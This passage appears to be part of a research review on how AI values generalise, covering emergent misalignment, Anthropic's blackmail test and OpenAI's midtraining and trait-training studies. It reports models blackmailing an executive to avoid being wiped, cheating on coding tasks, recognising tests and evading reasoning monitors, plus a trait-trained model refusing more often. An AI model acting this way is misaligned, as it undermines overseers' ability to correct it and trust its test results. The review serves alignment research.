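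Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it doesn't depend on code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Mild misalignment also appeared when the training data mixed good and bad examples, with 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code being bad.

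Imitation can't fully explain why the misalignment spreads, because it also spread when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. The score for an answer carries very little information, so they suggest the training drew on something the model had already learned.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, which is what the training rewards, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in misaligned models improved their behaviour.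 Some models that wrote out their reasoning even mentioned having a "bad boy" persona.

Later work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they looked for the web documents that best matched these features, they found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant structure in models before any bad training, so it can't simply be a product of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment limited to one task, such as giving bad advice only about cars.

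Other researchers doubt that malice in the data is necessary. *Position* (2026) reports that training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of a model's coherent answers misaligned, and training on toilet humour made 4.5% misaligned. An earlier study found about 4% after training on insecure code. A malicious character is a less natural explanation when a model has learned only odd tastes, although toilet humour may suggest a particular sort of speaker.

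The effect may also be easier to reverse in some experiments than in others. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in answer length in the training data. With the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which came from different data, but it shows that a difference as trivial as answer length can make retraining look more effective than it is.

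*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering eight open models and 13 bad datasets. It tests for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and leaves out questions from the same field as the training data. Its measure resembles the formula for a rising transfer score, with bad behaviour in place of a value. Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.565, which means training moved it more than half of the way from its original score to the worst possible one. Qwen3.8 27B averaged 0.001. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible.

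Ministral, at one extreme, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Qwen, at the other, may have seemed so resistant because the training method changed only part of its unusual architecture. Still, training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning by itself was not responsible.

Domingues and colleagues also found that the test many studies use, which counts bad answers to the same eight questions, can miss a good deal of bad behaviour. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced almost no bad answers to those questions, but it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. Models with identical results on the eight questions often differed considerably in which kinds of bad behaviour had increased.

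### Too shallow in one test, too broad in another

GPT-4o seems to make opposite mistakes in the Deep Value Benchmark and in research on emergent misalignment. In the benchmark, after seeing a user choose a value and a style together, it followed the style 75% of the time. In the misalignment research, after learning to write insecure code, it adopted something like a general intention to do harm that extended far beyond code. Language models can therefore learn either a superficial pattern or a deeper one.

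One possible explanation is that a system adopts whichever pattern is easiest to use. For the CoinRun agent, that was moving in one direction. For GPT-4o, formal language was visible in every example, while the model had to infer the value behind the choices. A villain is a complicated idea, but a model trained on many stories about villains may imitate one more easily than it learns a new habit of being wrong only about cars. The two tests also differ in method, since the benchmark put examples in a prompt without changing the model, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

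If this explanation is right, people will often misjudge how a model will generalise, because what is simple for the model may not be simple for them. Few people would have grouped faulty code with bank robbery. The weak predictions from written descriptions of values are consistent with this. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the bad training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In the work on transfer between values, too, the model's existing structure partly predicted the effects of training.

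These experiments also do not test the hardest problems of value generalisation. The researchers knew that the agent should get the coin and that the model should not recommend robbing a bank. No experiment included a case like the patient on a ventilator, where people disagreed about what the value required.

When the intended value is clear, the best evidence for a remedy comes from comparing CoinRun with the Deep Value Benchmark. In the Deep Value Benchmark, forty examples helped no more than five when either the value or its usual cue could explain all of them. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in one level out of 50 made a large difference, because those levels rewarded the agent for getting the coin and not for going right. Developers can include such cases only if they know which cues will stop matching the value, and for a technology that doesn't exist yet, they may have to guess.

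## Can training produce values that hold in unfamiliar situations?

Developers who can't predict which cues will stop matching a value want training that generalises well beyond its examples. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published experiments on this, and their results at first seem to conflict.

Anthropic's work began with a failure in tests it reported in 2025, which put models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's emails and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe the agent and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4, tried to blackmail him.

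Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame the agent's misconduct on a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas the agent in the test acted through tools such as email. They suggest that in situations that safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AI systems, much of which probably came from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. They also considered whether training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, but further reinforcement learning made their experimental models behave better, which counts against that explanation.

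### Refusals, reasons and advice

The team first tried to reduce misconduct by training Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write scenarios that tempted an AI agent to do something unethical to achieve its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent resisted. These totalled roughly 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, which average a little less than a word. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, average misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

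They then kept the same kind of scenario and improved the responses. Claude wrote these with an extra instruction to think carefully about an AI agent's role, admit uncertainty and act openly within established rules. The team deleted this instruction before training the new model on the responses. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

The agent behaves well in both sets of transcripts but explains its behaviour differently. In a transcript written without the instruction, an AI system that inspects damaged propellers decides against sabotaging a competitor and explains why in a sentence about its integrity. In one written with the instruction, an agent that could falsify performance data lists its obligations, notes that the comparison really is unfair, and plans to object through the proper channels. The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because the team got similar results when they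 repeated some of the comparisons between sets with 8,000 transcripts in each.

The most efficient training data looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user has a dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, someone responsible for a power grid's security asks how much of the network the automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval, since attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps on its own, and leaves the people who run the grid to decide the threshold.

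| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, with refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |

Three million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model trained on advice also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Kutasov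 and colleagues warn that training on near-copies can remove the symptom a test measures without fixing the underlying problem, so that developers lose their means of detecting it.

The last row of the table comes from an ablation, an experiment that leaves out one step of a process to see how much it contributed. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a question based on part of Anthropic's constitution, improved the question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Misconduct rose to 2% when Claude didn't improve the question, a change within the margin of error. It rose to 19% when Claude didn't rewrite the answer, almost as high as with no extra data. So practice with dilemmas did very little unless the answers were excellent. But the rewriting could change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so we can't tell from the ablation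 which of the two mattered.

### Teaching a character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what a model expects of AI systems in the first place. They took models that had only been through pretraining and trained them on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. After some ordinary chat training, the models took the blackmail test. The documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. (The starting rate is higher than 22% because this was a different test of a less finished model.)

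Models learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations. When the team turned each document into a question and answer, models remembered less of the content and made up more. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that training on a chat with an invented answer may also teach them that the assistant makes things up.

Some of the stories described an AI character's inner life as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 of these cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers admit that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well.

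*Alignment Pretraining* had tested a similar idea under tighter control. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. The models then had to choose between two actions, such as making a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had written training documents about the situations in one set of questions. They drew the other set from textbooks and wrote no training documents about its situations.

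| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by documents | Bad choices, textbook situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good documents made up only about 1% of the text but helped more than removing most discussion of AI, and they helped equally in situations that no document had described. All the models then had the same further training, which included safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good documents still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the very end of pretraining worked almost as well, so developers could apply the method to a model they already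 have. The method did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### An effect that faded with distance

Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested whether documents from the same collection also influence how a model acts as an agent. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

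The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, totalling about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and question answering. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or masked the effect of the documents.

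On the original two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study. In chat tests on topics such as deception and harmful advice, the copies that had read about good and bad AI scored about the same on all but two tests. When the copies acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable.

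Oddly, training on documents about misbehaving AI sometimes helped. In the chat tests, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither. On a benchmark that measures concern for people's long-term well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI did best. OpenAI has no firm explanation, but suggests that documents about alignment failures of any kind make those failures more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. *Alignment Pretraining* found a hint of the same effect. After the further training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text.

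In Anthropic's study, Kutasov and colleagues compared training on documents about an AI system that behaves well with training on no such documents. They did not train a model on an equal number of documents about an AI system that behaves badly, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% could come from the documents' topic rather than the good behaviour they describe.

### Rewarding good conduct directly

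In OpenAI's next study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model's own conduct. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They had a language model write difficult conversations to test each trait in twelve fields such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for grading the answers. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and the other 95% was standard material. A baseline model had the same amount of training, all on standard material.

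In one test question, a student had lost the data from an enzyme experiment 45 minutes before the report was due. The baseline model suggested including typical values labelled as illustrative. The trait-trained model told the student not to invent numbers, and to submit the methods with a plan for repeating the measurements.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and got significantly worse on three. In a stricter experiment, the special 5% contained only conversations about health. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, in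 which training on bad health advice made OpenAI's models behave badly in general.

The conversations alone did not produce the effect. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing to answer, and the trait-trained model did refuse more. It refused 24% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5%. But when the researchers looked only at questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

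The trained behaviour was also harder to undo. A prompt that encouraged bad medical guidance cut the baseline's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful guidance. The trait-trained model also held up better when the researchers later trained it on bad medical advice. In that experiment, however, they compared it with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so standard reinforcement learning might give the same protection.

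### Why did the results differ?

| | Anthropic's documents | OpenAI's documents | OpenAI's trait training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learned from | Documents about Claude and its constitution, and stories about good AI | Documents about many fictional AI systems | Rewards for its own answers |
| Other training before the tests | General chat, and in some runs rewards for avoiding harm | Mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training | Standard reinforcement learning at the same time |
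| Compared with | No documents | No documents, and documents about bad AI | The same amount of standard training |
| Main result | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | The effect faded away from the training material | Gains on 44 of 53 tests |

Anthropic's largest collection had somewhat over 300 million tokens, about the same as OpenAI's, so the quantity of text can't explain why Anthropic's documents worked better.

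Later safety training is a more plausible explanation, though it can't be the whole one. If documents mainly prepare a model to learn good conduct later, an experiment without safety training would miss most of their benefit. Kutasov and colleagues found that the advantage of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and that combining the two improved the model more than either did alone. But blackmail had already fallen sharply before that stage, when the models had been trained on general chat data but not on safety data.

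The documents also differed in whom they described. Anthropic's were largely about Claude, and its later training taught the model to answer as Claude. OpenAI's featured AI systems with invented names such as Astra and Quill, and nothing afterwards told the model that it was one of them. A model could learn from these documents how good AI systems behave in fiction without applying this to itself. The effect of the name in Anthropic's sabotage test fits this explanation. But Anthropic got some improvement from stories alone, and the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* were also about AI in general.

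Differences between the tests may explain some of the conflict between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results, which agree best where the tests overlap. Anthropic's headline figure is for blackmail, one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents clearly did better than its bad ones. OpenAI's other tests covered conduct that Anthropic's document experiments measured less directly, such as cheating on code.

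Trait training avoids several of these difficulties. It rewards the model's own behaviour, so the model doesn't have to identify with a character in a document. It also runs alongside the standard training, so no later stage can weaken its effects before the tests. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, it worked without any earlier training on synthetic documents.

These explanations are still guesses, because the studies used different models and changed many things at once. A better experiment would duplicate each of the three models from OpenAI's document study, give safety training to one version of each, and run Anthropic's tests on all of them. If the good documents helped only the models with safety training, skipping that training would be the main reason for the disappointing result.

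### Should developers teach reasons or rules?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating it, and that doing both seems to work best. This may be because demonstrations underdetermine the rule behind them. An agent that declines to expose Kyle's affair might be following the rule "never mention affairs", "never threaten an executive" or "never use someone's private life to control them". A refusal alone fits all three, but an explanation shows which feature of the situation mattered, much as moving the coin did for the CoinRun agent. Only the last rule would also forbid the elderly parent's assistant from timing its suggestions for the lonely hour after a cancelled visit.

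However, the experiments do not compare reasons with rules as directly as this argument requires. No group of models learned from an explicit list of rules. The instruction that produced the best responses to near-copies also told Claude to work within established rules and let humans make the final decision, so many of the reasons it gave were reasons for obeying rules. Trait training also generalised widely, and it graded answers against specific criteria without setting out to teach why they were good. The successful methods clearly share a varied set of hard cases and a demanding standard for the answers.

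Reasoning can also lead a model to misconduct. Some of the models that blackmailed Kyle explained themselves at length, calling it "an ethical gray area" before deciding that the stakes justified it. A firm rule against blackmail would have stopped them. Sunstein's case for crude rules was strongest where people's own interests are at stake, and an agent facing deletion is in a similar position. Reasons are most useful in situations too new for any rule to cover. For conduct that is almost always wrong, a model can have both the rule and the reasons behind it.

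A model may also learn to recite principles without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by comparing models trained on different sets of documents. Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. That is reassuring, but the models with better recall had often been trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and conduct separately.

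They also found that, after training on the documents, models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. Claude Opus 4.5 did too, even after much more training. These models have learned facts about Claude's values but don't fully treat them as facts about themselves.

Recitation alone can't explain all the results, because declining to send a threatening email is an action, at least within the test. But the reasons in the training data were explanations written for a reader, and the team had switched off the longer private reasoning that Claude can do before it answers. A model might learn to write better explanations and make better choices without the explanations guiding the choices. Researchers could test this by altering the reasons partway through a response and checking whether the decision changed too.

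### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence comes from tests, and a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, and misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise. If it detects half the tests, researchers will measure a misconduct rate of 10%. If training teaches it to detect 90% of them, they will measure 2%, even though its behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

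Training on near-copies of a test seems especially likely to have this effect. Training on documents about AI safety might too, a possibility that OpenAI says future work on midtraining should control for. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one version of the problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have read about it. The models could still have found it suspicious that the emails revealed both an affair and a shutdown.

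Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this more directly. Sixteen of their 53 tests used privacy-protected material from real use of OpenAI's products, which a model would find harder to identify as tests. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of these 16, but the average gain across them was only 3.6 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 tests. The difference may only mean that the baseline already did well on ordinary requests and had less room to improve, but we would also expect it if part of the improvement depended on recognising tests.

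The problem is growing as models become more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for its newest model at the time, acknowledged that not observing failures does not establish reliability across settings. The news site Transformer quoted Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, as saying that the model recognised tests so often that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way.

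Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that, among the main findings, the model showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Each finding makes the other more worrying, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to discover that it has recognised a test. Mowshowitz infers that unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested by the company. The findings don't establish this, but researchers who repeat the 2026 experiments on newer models will find a low rate of misconduct harder to interpret.

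### A new test is not a new world

Even if no model ever recognised a test, these experiments would cover only a mild kind of unfamiliarity. Kutasov and colleagues call their blackmail test out of distribution because it differs in format and subject from the training data. The model learned by advising users and then had to act as an agent. Jagadeesh and colleagues use the term similarly, but they acknowledge that a single tendency towards honesty could improve results on their tests of deceptive reasoning, cheating on code and truthful answers, even though these tests look quite different. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since it would explain why a small amount of training has such broad effects.

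Such transfer is valuable because most of the harm AI systems could do soon would involve familiar wrongs in new settings. But blackmail is wrong in an email system for the same reasons as in a conversation, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance, as with CoinRun. Being more honest or compassionate would not have been enough for doctors to decide whether a patient on a ventilator was dead, and it would not be enough for the parent's assistant to decide how much contact with family a life of constant bliss is worth.

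The methods also depend on someone who already has good answers. In Anthropic's ablation, nearly all the benefit of the advice came from the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. In OpenAI's study, the benefit came from grading criteria that described what a good response would do. Both methods take judgement that a model or its developers can exercise with care and guidance, and train another model to exercise it by default. If the constitution doesn't settle whether deleting one of two identical minds is a killing, the model that rewrites the answers has to decide for itself how the value applies, and training will then pass its guess on to the other model.

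## What can an AI do when its values give no clear answer?

When an AI system meets a case its training didn't settle, it has options besides acting on its best guess. The elderly parent's assistant, choosing between a week with the bliss device and an ordinary week, could notice that its values give no clear answer, hedge between the possible answers, ask somebody, or try to extend what it has learned to the new case. Researchers have built versions of all four responses, though mostly for robots and games.

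### Noticing the right kind of novelty

Almost everything the assistant encounters is new in some way. The daughter has a new coat, or the chemist has changed a medicine's packaging. If the assistant alerted the parent to everything unfamiliar, the alerts would be constant and the parent would soon turn them off. Armstrong therefore distinguishes being out of distribution from being out of distribution in a way that could be relevant to values.

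One way to tell them apart is to check whether the candidate value functions disagree about what to do. They disagree about the device but not about a holiday that raises both contentment and contact. However, this check misses anything that no candidate measures, such as the parent's privacy. A good detector would also have to identify features that people might care about but all the candidates leave out, which is much harder.

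An experiment that Plaut supervised tested methods for deciding when to ask for help in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand wall because the coin had always been there. At each step the agent could carry on or ask for help, in which case an expert took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared how much reward was earned under each method for a given rate of asking. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asks when it gives no action a high probability. In the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step, so it asks mostly on levels that have gone on for a long time.

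Plaut suspects that moving the coin is a subtler change than the detectors were designed to catch. The picture looks normal, and the coin's position matters only to someone who knows that the coin might be the goal. The rule that catches slow levels also had an advantage it would often lack elsewhere, because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun and the agent had time to get stuck there. An assistant that wrongly favoured the device would buy it on the first afternoon, before any delay could reveal the mistake.

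The probability a language model assigns to its chosen answer is a rough measure of its doubt. Plaut's team tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. In models trained for chat, right answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models, though answers given a probability of 90% were not necessarily right 90% of the time. The team could check this because every question had a correct answer. Nobody has an answer key for the device, so a model's confidence about it is much harder to check.

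### Hedging between possible values

Suppose an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths, rewarding it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that took her reward function literally might drive through it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat her reward function as evidence of what she wants, and as good evidence only for the kind of environment she wrote it for.

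Let w̃ be the weights that Alice wrote for each type of terrain, M̃ the environment she had in mind, and w a guess at the weights she really wants. The probability of the guess is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the guess was before Alice wrote anything. φ̃ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows her reward function in M̃, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour would be if the guess were right. β reflects how skilled Alice is at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she could have written, so a guess gains support only if her choice scores better under that guess than the alternatives would have.

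M̃ contains no lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The guesses that lava loses 100 points and that it earns 100 points are therefore equally well supported. The robot learns a good deal about grass but nothing about lava, and it can identify which of the two it has learned about.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot sampled plausible guesses about the intended reward and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It ran into lava less often than a robot that took the reward function literally, even when it had no label for lava and received only a list of 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder when software first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

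Judging options by their worst case instead of their average can change the choice. Suppose the parent's assistant thinks that "contentment alone" and "contact alone" are equally likely to be right. If it averages the scores, it chooses the device, which gets 10 against 6.5 for the ordinary week. If it picks the option with the best worst case, it chooses the ordinary week, whose lowest score is 6, over the device, whose lowest score is 0. Averaging amounts to acting on a single compromise value function, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, so it ignores the uncertainty the robot has calculated.

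But the cautious answer depends on where each candidate's scale starts. Adding the same number to all of a candidate's scores can change which option has the best worst case, even though the candidate still ranks the options in the same order. Each pair in the table lists contentment first and contact second.

| Scores counted from | Device week | Ordinary week | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
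| Zero on both measures | 20, 0 | 6, 7 | Ordinary week (6 against 0) |
| The ordinary week | +14, −7 | 0, 0 | Ordinary week (0 against −7) |
| The device week | 0, 0 | −14, +7 | Device (0 against −14) |
| The better option on each measure | 0, −7 | −14, 0 | Device (−7 against −14) |

The parent is the same in every row. Averaging avoids this problem because the device always leads by 3.5 points, but the average still depends on how much weight each measure gets.

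Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that rewards need a reference point, and tried several. Measuring rewards relative to the robot's starting position makes it stay there when it is very unsure. Measuring them relative to its typical behaviour in training makes it look for something familiar to do. The second worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps were so similar to the old ones that a familiar route usually existed. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

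Worst-case planning can also make an AI avoid unfamiliar things that are good. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to doing better, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes up this idea.

### Asking for help

Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a worktop that was always clear, but now finds a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three. Developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything. People could watch the robot constantly, but there would soon be too many robots to watch, and people may react too slowly to stop a mistake. An AI supervisor could also misjudge the vase. Plaut therefore aims to train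 systems to recognise such cases themselves, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives.

Trial and error can't replace asking when some mistakes are permanent. In an example known as "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to a reward of 0 for ever. An agent can find out which is which only by taking one of them, and it can't undo that choice.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that a mentor can solve this problem. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks for help when its situation is unlike anything it has seen. The mentor then shows it what to do in that situation. The proof relies on local generalisation, the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation works nearly as well in similar ones, and less reliably as the similarity decreases. For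 example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably a good guide to a 3.1 mm spot.

Regret here means the gap between the mentor's expected reward and the agent's. Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the number of questions were the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 questions in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million, so the share of steps on which it asked would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

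This is a strong result for an agent whose mentor knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper from the same line of work, allows the mentor's choices to be suboptimal and measures the agent against that mentor. If the mentor has no settled view about the device and guesses, an agent that copies the guesses will have no regret. The paper also assumes that the mentor's way of answering stays fixed, which may not be true of a person who keeps hearing about strange new options.

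The algorithm in the 2025 paper must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. For values, it may not even be clear what a perfect measure would be. People who disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator is dead also disagree about which familiar patients that patient most resembles.

Plaut and Sarah Liaw have studied an agent that has nobody to ask for help. It can either follow its trained policy or take a safe action, such as doing nothing, which always earns 0. The agent tries its policy only in situations fairly close to its training, learns where the policy fails, and always takes the safe action in stranger situations. They prove that its regret, measured against the best possible policy, also grows more slowly than time. The proof requires that rewards never drop suddenly as situations become stranger, and that situations keep arriving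 at random from the same distribution. The result therefore applies better to an agent that has moved to a new world than to one whose world keeps changing.

Language models act more safely when told to quit tasks they aren't sure are safe. Plaut's team gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved using software tools, and an AI judge scored each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. One prompt told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. The team had not yet tested a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so some of the improvement may come from the emphasis on safety rather than the option to quit.

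People can also answer questions before anything is at stake. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a simulator on recordings of a car-racing game. A person drives in the simulator for a few minutes and may go off the road, then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each preference. Preferences justified by safety count for more than ordinary ones. Using these reasons made the trained driving agent safer, but sometimes reduced its performance. The parent could try out a new kind of holiday this way, but a simulator trained on recordings of ordinary life would have no data about the device.

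### Extending values to the new case

An AI system would need to ask less often if it could work out what its training might have meant. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning several interpretations of the same data. ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, comes partly from Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked on concept extrapolation.

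Suppose every husky in a set of labelled training photographs stands in snow and every other dog stands on grass. A classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting huskies or by detecting snow. ACE trains two classifiers to label these photographs correctly. It also gives them new, unlabelled photographs, including some of huskies on grass, finds the ones on which the classifiers disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree about those more confidently. If this works, one classifier identifies huskies and the other identifies snow, and a person needs to label only a few of the new photographs to show which classifier they want.

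ACE has to assume a minimum rate at which the two concepts disagree. With 1,000 new photographs and a minimum of 10%, it would train the classifiers to disagree on 100 of them. ACE is more flexible than two earlier methods, which work best when the concepts disagree about half the time or all the time, but its performance still depends on the minimum. In tests on six datasets, a version that assumed a rate of 50% outperformed the other methods when the true rate was at least that high, but did badly when it was lower.

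Daniels and colleagues can estimate the rate without labels, but their method still requires examples of the new situation. For the parent's assistant, there would have been none before anyone invented the device. Even afterwards, an option that separates contentment from contact might turn up once in 10,000 decisions. If ACE assumed a minimum of 10%, it would push the classifiers to disagree about hundreds of cases where they should agree.

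Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game CoinRun. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward, and ACE produced two possible reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end of the level, and the other rewarded getting the coin. A person then looked at a picture of success under each and chose the coin.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
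|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without any training | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

Having a single answer helped, and so did hedging without one. Averaging suits CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then carry on to the right, which satisfies both reward functions. It works less well for the parent, who can't spend the same week both in constant bliss and in close contact with the family. Armstrong and colleagues describe the CoinRun challenge as solved, but their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised on levels of the new kind, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

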